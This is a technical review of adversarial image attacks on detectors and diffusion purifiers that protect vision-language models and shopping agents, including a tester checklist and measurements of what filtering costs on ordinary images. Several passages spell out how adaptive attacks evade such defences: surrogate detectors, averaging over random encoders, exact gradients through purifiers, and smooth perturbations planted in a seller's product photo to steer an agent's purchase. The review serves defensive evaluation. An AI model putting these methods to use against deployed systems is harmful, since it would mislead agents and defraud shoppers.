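"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods" tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small color photographs. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attackers who ignored the detector, because the designers had tested only weak attacks. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. When the attacker took the detector into account, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images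 such as digits.

Keeping the detector's weights secret didn't help much either. The attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data, computed perturbations against it, and got 98% of them past one of the real detectors.

The most resistant detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then searched for a perturbation that worked on average over several random versions of the network, and 98% of the images evaded the detector. On color photographs, these perturbations had to be about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them. So randomness makes attacks harder, but a failed attack may only mean that the testers optimized the wrong thing.

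These tests used tiny images and old networks, but a newer result is similar. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far let the attacker optimize against their detector, its AUROC for one attack fell from 98.9% to 82.4%. They call this substantial discrimination, and the detector did beat four rivals that use distances between encodings. An operator would be less satisfied, because under the bell-curve assumption an AUROC of 82.4% means catching about 37% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and about 16% at 1%. The assumption seems reasonable here because, for the ablation test without an adaptive attacker, it predicts that the detector catches 93% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, almost exactly what they measured.

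Some attackers evade a detector without knowing that it exists. M-Attack, one of the attacks on VALD, uses random crops while computing the perturbation. When Kadvil and colleagues limited their defense to crops, its captions for these images were no better than with no defense. Adding blur, masking and JPEG compression fixed that, but an attacker can also average over those transformations when computing the perturbation. MirrorCheck failed similarly with one CLIP encoder. Attacked images scored as *more* similar to their redrawn versions than clean images did, probably because the attack had used the same encoder to compute its perturbations.

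### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to classifying the attacked image correctly than it may seem. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2, with no extra training data.

Here a detector means a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust for a picture *x* if it accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of *x*. The new classifier receives an image *x̂* that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, and works as follows:

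1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it accepts the image, give its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of *x̂* for an image that it accepts, and give the label of that one.

The search must succeed, because the clean picture *x* is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, *x′*, first. But *x′* is within ε/2 of *x̂*, and *x̂* is within ε/2 of *x*, so *x′* is within ε of *x*. The detector is robust up to that distance, so any image it accepts there gets the right label.

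For example, suppose a color value is 120 in the clean image, the detector has a range of 8 steps, and the attacker moves the value 4 steps, to 124. The search covers 120 to 128, which includes the clean value and stays within 8 steps of it. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem is useful as a check on published claims. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data kept about 79% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs under perturbations of 4/255. Anyone who reported 90% for a detector at 8/255 was therefore implying a classifier much more robust than that. He compared the claims for 14 detectors with the best robust classifiers, and 12 of them implied this kind of breakthrough. The claims for feature squeezing, for instance, implied at least 67% accuracy at a perturbation size where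 the best classifier reached 54%. The detectors probably seemed this robust because most of the papers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible, or that any particular one will fail. Nobody can carry out the search in step 2 efficiently for a real neural network, so the resulting classifier is only theoretical. Tramèr argues that even enormous amounts of computation at inference time are unlikely to make a classifier robust, because data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. If computation could do this, a strong detector would be less surprising. The theorem also doesn't extend to adversarial patches, because its proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not.

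This limit also doesn't apply to attackers who don't know about the detector, and a detector may do very well against them. Even in the worst case, detection covers twice the perturbation budget that classification does. Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The check requires error rates at a fixed threshold. It cannot be applied to DE-FIVE's published results because they include only an AUROC, which gives no useful bound on its own.

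### MirrorCheck's reply: choose the encoders at random

Fares and colleagues knew this history and built a second, randomized version of MirrorCheck. For each image, it picks one of several text-to-image models and a few encoders from a larger collection, then adds a little random noise to the encoders' weights. They argue that an attacker can't predict the combination, and that adaptive attacks become computationally intractable.

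The researchers tested MirrorCheck against BPDA and EOT, the techniques that defeat non-differentiable and random filters. The caption blocks the gradient because it consists of separate words, so they trained a small network to connect the captioning model to the image generator. The attacker knew all ten encoders and averaged over them. MirrorCheck was still right in about 95% of cases with three encoders per image and little noise, and in over 98% with seven or more encoders.

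The test covered only ten pairs of images and targets, too few for the result to be impressive. Even if a detector catches all ten attacks, it could still miss about a quarter of attacks in general. The search also ran for only 100 steps.

The detector did worse in their other adaptive test, where the attacker optimized against one to five of the encoders it actually used. Without added noise, accuracy was 55% with one encoder and rose to 75% with five. With noise, it rose from 50% to 85%. The paper says that accuracy "remains high" even when the attacker knows every encoder, but if half the images were clean, 50% is no better than guessing. The attacks were somewhat weaker, producing captions less similar to the attacker's target than the ordinary attack did. When the attacker did not know two of the encoders, accuracy was 80% to 90%.

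The claim that attacks are intractable also looks too strong, as it did for random resizing, because an attacker who averages over ten encoders does only roughly ten times the work of attacking one. Random selection would help more if the collection included private encoders that differ substantially from public ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested MirrorCheck only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The published adaptive tests all appear to come from its designers, so an operator shouldn't rely on its resistance to adaptive attacks until someone else has seriously tried to break it.

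### Nine attacks among ten thousand alarms

Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will catch nine attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary images, so only about one in 1,100 flagged images is malicious. At a minute per image, checking them by hand would take about 167 hours of work a day.

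The next table keeps the ten attacks and the 90% detection rate and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

The published detectors in this section belong in the top two rows. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, but even that is far too high for a service like this to treat each flag as an attack. It is also hard to show that a detector is good enough, because to be reasonably sure that its false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, an operator would have to run it on about 300,000 clean images without a single false alarm. Vendors' own classifiers for injected instructions, which a later section covers, have the same problems.

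Accuracy and precision can hide the problem. A detector that never flags anything would be 99.999% accurate on these million images. Kadvil and colleagues report a precision of 1 for every attack, meaning that all flagged images were attacks. But each of those test sets contained only attacked images, so false alarms were impossible.

Rechecking flagged images with a second detector removes fewer false alarms than it would if the detectors erred independently, because they often flag the same clean images. If two detectors each flagged 5% of clean images independently, both would flag only 0.25%. In VALD, the second stage cleared about 1% of all clean images, which left roughly 4% still flagged.

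False alarms add up over an agent's screenshots, as they do over the photos on one page. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, a task with 20 screenshots has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance is probably lower because successive screenshots resemble each other. For the same reason, a page that triggers the detector once may well trigger it at every step.

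An operator can trust flags more where attacks are common or where it can combine evidence. Three flagged photos from one new seller deserve more attention than three from unrelated sellers. But the three flags are not independent, because a seller's photos often share the same camera, lighting and editing.

### What to do with a flag

With so many false alarms, the response to a flag matters about as much as the detector itself.

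*Blocking* a flagged image stops the attacks that the detector catches, but it does the most harm when the detector is wrong. In the webshop, an honest seller's photo disappears and the agent will probably buy from someone else. At a million images a day, that would happen 10,000 times. Each visible rejection also helps an attacker, who can submit variants until one passes. Blocking makes most sense for uploads, where an honest user can send another picture.

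*Purifying* only the flagged images makes false alarms much less harmful. If a purifier lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 10 points and the detector flags 1% of them, the average loss is 0.1 points. But attacks the detector misses never reach the purifier. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and the purifier neutralizes 80% of those, the system stops 72% of attacks, compared with 80% if it purified everything. An adaptive attacker may need to evade only the detector, which could be easier than defeating the purifier.

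VALD uses a variant of this. When it flags an image, the VLM describes the altered copies as well as the original, and a larger language model merges the descriptions, keeping what most of them agree on. An image that passes takes 1.9 seconds, up from 1.8 with no defense, and a flagged one takes 22.9. If 5% of images are flagged, the average is about 3 seconds. Captions of clean images didn't get worse, and captions of attacked images recovered most of their quality. The method fails when the copies share an error. For one noisy picture of two motorcycles, the VLM reported three in most of the copies, and the error remained in the final caption.

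*Asking the user* works best if the question is about the outcome, such as whether the jacket in the basket is the one they wanted, because few people can tell whether a photo contains a perturbation. Answering takes little effort in a chat, and no extra effort if the shop already asks for confirmation before payment. However, users will soon learn to click through frequent warnings, and an agent that works unattended has nobody to ask.

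*Withholding tools* lets the assistant keep answering but stops it from making payments, sending messages or changing files. A false alarm then causes a delay, and a real attack can't directly trigger the most damaging actions. The restriction should last as long as the flagged image, or anything the assistant wrote about it, remains in the conversation, because otherwise the assistant could act on the bad information a step later. Withholding tools doesn't protect against harm from the answer itself, for instance when the assistant misreads a medicine box.

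It is probably best for a shopping agent to purify flagged photos, require the user's confirmation before paying, and block a seller only after a person has checked the seller's photos. The operator can then set a fairly strict threshold, because most false alarms will add only a little computing time and one extra question.

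## Testing a purifier against an attacker who knows it

Most of the purifier results so far come from tests in which the attacker did not know about the purifier. For several years researchers lacked a reliable way to compute a perturbation against a purifier and the model together, so diffusion purifiers looked much stronger than they were.

The most careful tests use image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes, because even images this small can take days to test. The attacks are untargeted, which makes them easier than the webshop seller's task.

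### Why early attacks failed

With a purifier in front of the model, the attacker's gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles:

- DiffPure runs a deep network over and over, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers. On the way it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.
- Standard software stores the intermediate results of every layer until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of denoising steps.
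- The purifier draws new noise each time, so the gradient for one draw may point in a different direction from the gradient for the next.

Early testers therefore used approximations. The simplest was BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the filter did nothing. This defeats JPEG compression but barely works against DiffPure. When Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried it in *ADBM*, the classifier still labeled 81.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 90.5% of clean ones. This is probably because the purifier removes most of the fine pattern that an attacker adds by following such a gradient.

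DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method to compute the attack's gradient, which saves memory by solving a second equation backward from the final picture instead of storing the steps. They reported a robust accuracy of 71.3% against this attack, but the gradient is only approximate, and later work suggests that the attack was very weak. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reran it on a small sample, classified each attacked image from 50 purifications, and found an accuracy of 91.7%, almost the same as the 93.3% on clean images.

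### Exact gradients, many noise samples and enough steps

The solution to the memory problem is checkpointing, which trades computing time for memory:

1. Run the purifier as usual, but store only the picture and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified picture.
3. Rerun the last denoising step from its stored picture, with the same noise, and pass the gradient back through that step alone.
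4. Discard the intermediate results and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the incoming image.

If *x*ₜ is the picture with *t* denoising steps to go, each pass applies the chain rule once:

∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ = ∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ₋₁ · ∂*x*ₜ₋₁/∂*x*ₜ.

Each factor is exact, so the final gradient is too. In a test by Du and colleagues, memory use stayed constant and computing time doubled. The ordinary method ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

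Checkpointing is easy to get wrong, though. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report problems in all earlier implementations for diffusion purifiers. In some, rounding made the denoiser run at slightly different time steps when the software repeated a step. Others ignored part of the gradient in purifiers that use the incoming image to guide the denoising. The second error matters most for MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 92.7%, but restoring the missing gradients lowered it to 25.8%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

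To handle the purifier's randomness, the attacker averages gradients over several noise draws, as in EOT. Averaging 20 independent draws reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), DiffPure's robust accuracy was 69.0% against an attack with 20 search steps and one noise draw per step. It fell to 56.0% with ten draws per step, and to 48.9% with 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

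A test on that scale takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues calculate that 200 search steps, with 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, require 400,000 runs of the denoising network for a single image.

### DiffPure's falling score

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) improved on the adjoint method with a surrogate attack that computes gradients through a shortened denoising process. Li and colleagues then combined exact gradients with many noise draws and search steps. Their comparison of DiffPure's results at a budget of 8/255 shows how much its measured robustness depended on the test.

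| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
| Adjoint method (DiffPure's designers, 2022) | 71.3% |
| Exact gradients, too few steps or noise draws (2023) | 53.5% |
| Surrogate gradients (2023) | 51.1% |
| Exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 noise draws (2024) | 45.8% |

Li and colleagues also checked whether their attack had run long enough. Doubling the noise draws gave 45.6% and doubling the search steps gave 46.2%, both within the variation between repeated runs. More noise draws or search steps would therefore probably not lower the score much, but a different kind of attack still might.

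DiffPure's long chain of denoising steps seems to have made it harder to test without making it much safer. In a version that adds no new noise during denoising, cutting the steps from 100 to one left robust accuracy about the same (41.2% and 41.4%) and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.8%. An operator who can accept that small loss gets a purifier that runs much faster and takes far less compute to test.

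### DiffAttack and lucky draws

Kang and colleagues reported similar figures a year before Li and colleagues did. Their attack, DiffAttack, adds a second objective partway through the purifier, which pushes each partly denoised image away from the image that had the same amount of noise while noise was being added. This gives the attacker a usable signal that doesn't have to pass through the whole chain of steps. The attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 45.3% with one classifier and from 70.6% to 46.9% with a smaller one. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 41–44% to 28–33% across three classifiers.

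When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack with the smaller classifier and judged each final image by 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.6%. Their own exact-gradient attack reduced it to 42.8% on the same 510 images. They note that counting an attack as successful at the classifier's first mistake can overstate the attack's strength, because one unlucky noise draw may have caused the mistake. DiffAttack's approximate gradients may have weakened it about as much as its generous scoring inflated its results, which would explain why its published figure is so close to later ones.

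The same exact-gradient attack did even more damage to some other purifiers. One of them uses an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks, and changes the incoming picture over 1,500 small random steps to improve its score. This purifier's robust accuracy was 54.9% in an earlier test with BPDA, but Du and colleagues measured 6.1% on a slightly modified version with smoother gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept 22% accuracy with one classifier and 34% with another, though that test used only 100 images.

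### One purification, the worst of ten or a majority vote

A purifier is random, so the same attacked image can fool the model on one attempt and fail on the next. Any score therefore depends on the readout, the rule that turns several purifications into one answer. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds under three rules, assuming the purifications are independent.

| Share of purifications that fail | One purification | At least one failure in 11 | Majority of 11 fail |
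|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 43% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 91% | 1% |
| 60% | 60% | Over 99.9% | 75% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, warn that testing a single purification understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit an image. Kassis and colleagues agree and apply two stricter rules to DiffPure at 8/255. If the attacker succeeds when any of ten purifications fails, robust accuracy is 17.2%. If the classifier takes a majority vote over the ten, it is 39.5%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 12% to 21% under the first rule and 30% to 33% under the majority vote.

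Kassis and colleagues conclude that purifiers should always use a majority vote. That is sound advice for a classifier, but the right score for an assistant depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a single harmful answer can keep trying, so the right score is the chance of at least one failure. A seller's photo reaches thousands of shopping agents, each of which purifies it with its own random noise, so the seller gains in proportion to the average failure rate. If the shop reused one purified copy for every shopper, the average would no longer be the right score, because the seller could upload slightly different versions until one fooled the agent, and the shop would then serve that copy to everyone.

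Voting over several purifications helps when most of them give the right answer, but hurts when most give the wrong one. Du and colleagues saw both effects when they averaged the classifier's scores over 50 purifications instead of using one. Accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.3% on clean images but fell from 45.7% to 42.8% on attacked images. For an assistant, each vote also requires another run of the VLM. Voting can settle which of five products an agent buys, but free-text captions have no obvious majority.

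### Smooth perturbations defeat the vote

The attacks described so far change each pixel largely independently, and the purifier's noise covers much of that change. Kassis and colleagues also tried perturbations that change neighboring pixels together. These low-frequency changes survive random noise better, just as a slight brightening of a whole patch is hard for a purifier to remove.

Under this attack, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 3% with 128 purifications per image. On ImageNet, with eight purifications per image, it was zero for all three classifiers. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, as it scored 0.8%.

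These figures are not directly comparable with the results at 8/255, because the attack does not limit how much a single pixel can change. Instead, it keeps a computed measure of visual difference below a level that earlier studies had found inconspicuous. Kassis and colleagues show example images but did not test them on people. An operator should still take the result seriously, because a seller only needs a photo that looks normal and has no reason to limit the change to each pixel.

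*TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack and also measured 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers. Its own purifier was substantially more robust, including against perturbations computed on one of those two. But the direct attack used 64 images per trial and 20 noise draws per step, compared with 128 draws in the original CIFAR-10 attack, which is too little testing to show that the new purifier solves the problem.

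### How much protection comes from randomness

Liu and colleagues argue that a purifier's robustness comes mainly from randomness, and that the purifier may be weak at removing perturbations. To test this, they gave the attacker some or all of the exact noise values the purifier would use. One version of the purifier adds noise only at the start, and the other also adds it at every denoising step. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the first version lost almost all its robustness, while the second kept a good part. When the attacker knew all the noise, the second version lost most of its robustness too.

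This protection holds as long as the noise stays secret. The attacker then has to find a single perturbation that works for most draws of the noise, and at 8/255 even the long, exact-gradient attacks failed for around 40% of images. Kassis and colleagues also credit randomness for the resistance that remains under a majority vote. The two papers differ mainly on how far the protection extends, and the low-frequency results suggest that it doesn't extend to smooth perturbations.

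Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack through the purifier effectively targets the denoiser, making it produce pictures the classifier gets wrong. This is partly a relabeling, since their proof treats the effect of a changed input as a change in the denoiser's parameters. But it corrects the common assumption that the denoiser's output must be a faithful, or at least natural, picture. The denoiser is itself a neural network that an attacker can mislead.

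An operator has to protect the purifier's random seed, because an attacker who can predict it faces a fixed filter, which is much easier to beat. The software should draw the seed from an unpredictable source after the image arrives, and anyone who logs seeds for later investigation should restrict access to the log.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that attacks on larger images take much more computation. Their test of 1,024 images at 224 by 224 pixels took about seven days on eight consumer graphics cards. That is a serious burden for a tester, but it averages about 80 minutes per image on one card, which a seller promoting a single jacket could easily spare.

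### Improvements that survived a full test

Some changes to purifiers help modestly against adaptive attackers. Liu and colleagues trained DiffPure's diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations as well as random noise. Under their strongest attack, robust accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.8%. Li and colleagues' ADBM, which also trains on attacked images, raised it from 42.2% to 47.7% in their main comparison. A simpler change is to add more noise. Increasing the diffusion depth by half raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

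Other proposed improvements lowered robust accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, a version of DiffPure that steers the denoiser toward the incoming image scored 22.1%, about half the score of plain DiffPure.

Adversarially trained classifiers did considerably better than any purifier in this comparison when the attack matched their training, scoring 64% to 71% when each pixel could change by at most 8/255. They did worse than DiffPure when the limit applied to the total size of the perturbation instead. Under two such limits, they scored 8% to 12% and 28% to 32%, while DiffPure scored 44.3% and 60.8%.

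Purifiers are much stronger against attackers who cannot compute gradients through them. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on photographs of house numbers, where it had 93.9% accuracy on clean images. Three attacks that only query the model for its output reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy to between 9% and 17%, but left DiffPure's at 92% to 93%. A transfer attack left it at 91.5%. For an operator who keeps the purifier private, these figures reflect the likely threat better than 45.8% does, at least until the attacker works out which purifier it is and runs a copy.

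### DiffCAP's own adaptive test

Fu and colleagues tested their VLM purifier, DiffCAP, against BPDA alone and BPDA combined with EOT, at a budget of 8/255. They say it showed strong resilience. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs and its accuracy on general questions about photographs.

| Attack | Captions, no filter | Captions, DiffCAP | Questions, no filter | Questions, DiffCAP |
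|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.9 | 122.2 | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| Standard attack, unaware of DiffCAP | 11.3 | 123.4 | 23.4% | 67.5% |
| BPDA | 21.9 | 115.9 | 25.7% | 65.4% |
| BPDA with EOT | 19.5 | 114.9 | 27.1% | 66.9% |

The scores without a filter suggest that DiffCAP's excellent-looking results were achieved against weak attacks. In Fu and colleagues' main experiments, the standard attack reduced the unprotected model's caption score to 4.0 and its question accuracy to 2.9% with a budget of 2/255. Here the attacker could change each pixel four times as much but did less damage. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a properly run attack should never do worse with it. The different image samples used in the two experiments are unlikely to explain the gap in question accuracy between 2.9% and 23.4%.

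The adaptive attacks damaged the unprotected captions even less than the standard attack did. This is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have fitted those perturbations to purified images, and they could lose some of their effect on unpurified ones. But adding EOT should strengthen an attack on a random filter, and in four of the eight combinations of VLM and dataset that Fu and colleagues tested, the model protected by DiffCAP scored higher when the attack used EOT.

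BPDA was also a poor choice, because it did little against DiffPure. Exact gradients are harder to compute for DiffCAP because it decides when to stop adding noise by comparing a similarity with a threshold, and that decision has no useful gradient. A tester could get around this by letting DiffCAP choose its depth for each noise draw, holding that depth fixed and computing exact gradients through the rest. DiffCAP might still do well against such an attack, but its published adaptive test doesn't show whether it would. Until someone runs a stronger test, an operator should assume that an informed attacker can do much more damage than the table suggests.

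### A checklist for testers

1. *Compute exact gradients through the whole purifier.* Use checkpointing, reuse the same noise when rerunning each step, and include every path from the incoming image to the answer. Compare the result with ordinary gradients on a run short enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues' gradients agreed to within about one part in a million.
2. *Average over many noise draws.* Twenty per search step is a reasonable start for DiffPure. A purifier with more randomness may need more.
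3. *Check that the attack has converged.* Double the search steps, then the noise draws, and keep going until the score stops falling by more than the sampling error. With 500 images and an accuracy near 50%, that error is about 4 points either way. With 60 images it is about 13.
4. *Check that a larger budget never helps the defender.* Test the same images at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, with and without the filter. If accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is broken. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to zero.
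5. *Test smooth perturbations too.* A purifier that resists changes to individual pixels may fail completely against broad ones.
6. *Save the final attacked images and score them separately.* Purify each one at least 50 times with fresh noise. Report the average failure rate, the chance of at least one failure and the result under the readout that the product will use, with clean accuracy under the same readout.
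7. *Run transfer attacks as well.* They sometimes succeed where a badly computed gradient fails. Good results on classifiers are not enough here, as the transfer attack in *Grounding-Driven Attack* showed.
8. *Give the complete filter to outside testers.* They need the code, the weights and enough computing time to design their own attack. The designers of DiffPure and MimicDiffusion tested their own work, and in both cases other researchers later found a much lower robust accuracy.

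## What filtering costs on ordinary images, with a worked comparison for a shopping agent

Most images that reach an assistant have not been adversarially perturbed, but a filter that purifies every image alters those too. After purification, a VLM can usually still describe everyday photographs, but it often can't read small text.

### Text suffers first

Fu and colleagues applied several filters to unattacked images before giving them to LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the model's caption scores on COCO photographs, its accuracy on general questions about photographs and on TextVQA's questions about text in photographs, and the time each filter takes per image.

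| Filter | Captions (CIDEr) | General questions | Text questions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5% | 37.1% | 0 |
| JPEG with learned settings | 113.3 | 68.8% | 34.6% | 0.01 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 70.3% | 28.3% | 1.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 2.3 |

DiffPure lowers the caption score by 8% and accuracy on general questions by about 10%, but it reduces the number of correct answers about text by 44%. DiffCAP, which adds less noise, reduces that number by 24%. Learned JPEG reduces it least, although it lowers accuracy on general questions more than DiffCAP does. The filters rank in the same order on text with OpenFlamingo, where accuracy falls from 23.8% to 23.4% with learned JPEG, 18.6% with DiffCAP and 13.6% with DiffPure.

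An operator who tested DiffPure only on captions would therefore badly underestimate its cost for an agent that reads prices.

### Why small strokes vanish

Many diffusion models accept only pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. If a purifier shrinks a photo 1,024 pixels wide to that size, a letter 16 pixels tall becomes 4 pixels tall. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) assume that a character needs at least 5 by 5 pixels to be legible.

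The purifier's noise then makes the shrunken letter even harder to recover. Suppose the letter's upright stem is 2 pixels wide and 200 steps darker than its background. A diffusion depth of 0.4 leaves 44% of the contrast, or 88 steps, and adds noise of 114 steps to each pixel. At full size, the denoiser can average over the stem's 32 pixels, which reduces the noise to about 20 steps, so the stem still stands out. After shrinking, the stem is half a pixel wide and its contrast is halved to 100 steps. The noising step leaves 44 of those, while averaging over the stem's 4 pixels reduces the noise only to 57. The denoiser then has to fill in the stem from patterns in its training data, which includes little writing if it was trained on photographs.

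The VLM also reads small pictures less well, even without a purifier. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) measures this in Qwen3.5-4B with a probe, a small classifier that predicts each character from the vision encoder's output. The probe identified 82% of characters correctly when the model encoded a page as 3,796 image tokens, 40% at 1,024 tokens, 22% at 400 and 11% at 144, where guessing gives about 9%. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels comes to only 64 tokens if each token covers 32 by 32 pixels.

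Some purifiers damage text before they add any noise. Latent diffusion models, such as the InstructPix2Pix model behind CoDefend, first pass the picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds it. Wu and colleagues excluded words too small to survive the resizing, then checked how many of the rest a text recognizer could still read after the image was rebuilt.

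| Processing | Small words readable at 256 × 256 | Small words readable at 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 86.1% | 95.2% |
| Resizing and the FLUX.1 autoencoder | 50.7% | 83.7% |
| Resizing and the SD-XL autoencoder | 6.9% | 31.4% |

The choice of autoencoder affects how many words are readable far more than training on additional text-rich images does. When Wu and colleagues added 230,000 such images to one autoencoder's training data, the share of readable words of all sizes rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

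Image compression shows the same pattern. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested programs that use a diffusion model to rebuild heavily compressed pictures. On images compressed with StableCodec, one of these programs, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.8 points on general questions and 662 of 1,000 points on a text-reading test. With JPEG, it lost 13.3 points on general questions and 335 on text. The programs ran at different file sizes, so these figures can't be used to rank them, and none is a purifier. But a diffusion model filling in missing detail evidently produces convincing scenes more easily than correct letters.

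Standard image-quality scores do not always reflect damage to small text. *Neural Computers* (2026) reports that an autoencoder kept terminal text sharp at a font size of 13 pixels but visibly blurred it at 6 pixels, while the scores for the whole image stayed high because most of the image was background. A purifier test should therefore include questions whose answers depend on the text.

### Diagrams, noise and differences between models

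The same filter's effect on accuracy with diagrams varies a good deal between models. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) describes a test with 170 diagram questions. JPEG compression at quality 30 lowered the accuracy of a model labeled 3.8 Flash by 8.2 points, from 167 correct answers to 153. Three other models showed no significant loss. The harsher quality of 10 lowered 3.8 Flash's accuracy by only 4.1 points, and strong blur did not lower it. Repeating the clean test with identical requests changed three answers, so differences of a point or two mean little in a test of this size.

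The noise that a light purifier leaves behind also lowers performance on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues, who designed DiffPure-VLM, added random noise with a standard deviation of about 26 pixel steps to the images in MM-Vet, a test of general VLM skills. InternVL2-8B's score fell from 59.9 to 54.4, LLaVA-1.5's from 33.0 to 31.3 and MiniGPT-4's from 26.7 to 24.0.

Their remedy, retraining the model on noisy images, can also lower its scores. The retrained InternVL2 scored 56.2 on clean images, 3.7 points less than before, and 52.5 on noisy ones, which is also below the original. Retraining did help MiniGPT-4, which reached 27.3 on noisy images. Any loss from retraining affects every request, even when the purifier is off.

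Retraining can only address part of the problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguish the information that compression destroys from the model's unfamiliarity with compressed images. An add-on network trained on such images improved results by 10% to 30%, but it couldn't recover the lost information. Choosing a larger VLM isn't a reliable solution either, because larger models did not consistently lose less performance.

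### How the shopping-agent study worked

The most useful measurements for an agent come from AgenticPure, a test protocol that Lin and colleagues published in November 2026. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks. In the first, the model answers TextVQA questions about photographs at their original size. In the second, it sees a shop page with a product name in the search box and five numbered products, each with a photo, price and rating, and picks the product that matches the name.

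The attacker knows the VLM and the task. On TextVQA, the attacker can change the whole image by up to 8/255 and tries to cause any wrong answer. On a shop page, the attacker can change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 and tries to make the agent pick it.

Lin and colleagues computed eight perturbations for each shop page. Five are smooth patterns. The other three are hardened, meaning that the search applied random JPEG compression at qualities 60 to 95, rescaling, noise and blur, so they should survive a shop's own image processing. For each filter and page, the result counts only the most harmful perturbation. Without a filter, at least one of the eight made the agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages, so the agent was correct on at most 28% of pages.

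The main purifier is Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. The original version runs the denoising network 200 times, and Lin and colleagues also built a version that runs it four times. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates from each image how much noise to add, while DiffCAP sets the amount with its own stopping rule.

All of these process the image at full size, in overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. For comparison, one version of the four-step purifier shrinks the whole input to 256 by 256, as the original Divide-and-Conquer software does.

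Lin and colleagues chose all settings on a development set of 250 text questions, 200 ordinary shop pages and 60 attacked pages. They then repeated the main comparisons on a held-out set of 1,000 questions and 300 pages. The held-out pages show kinds of products that the development pages don't, which guards against settings that happen to suit a few products.

### Shrinking the page and counting the votes

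The next table shows how filtering affects performance on ordinary images in the development set. A draw is one random purification, and the time is for one draw on one shop page.

| Purifier | Text questions (points) | Text readout | Shop pages (points) | Seconds per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, input shrunk | 35.7 | Vote of 8 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| Four steps, full size | 4.0 | Vote of 20 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
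| 200 steps, full size | 11.4 | Average of 4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
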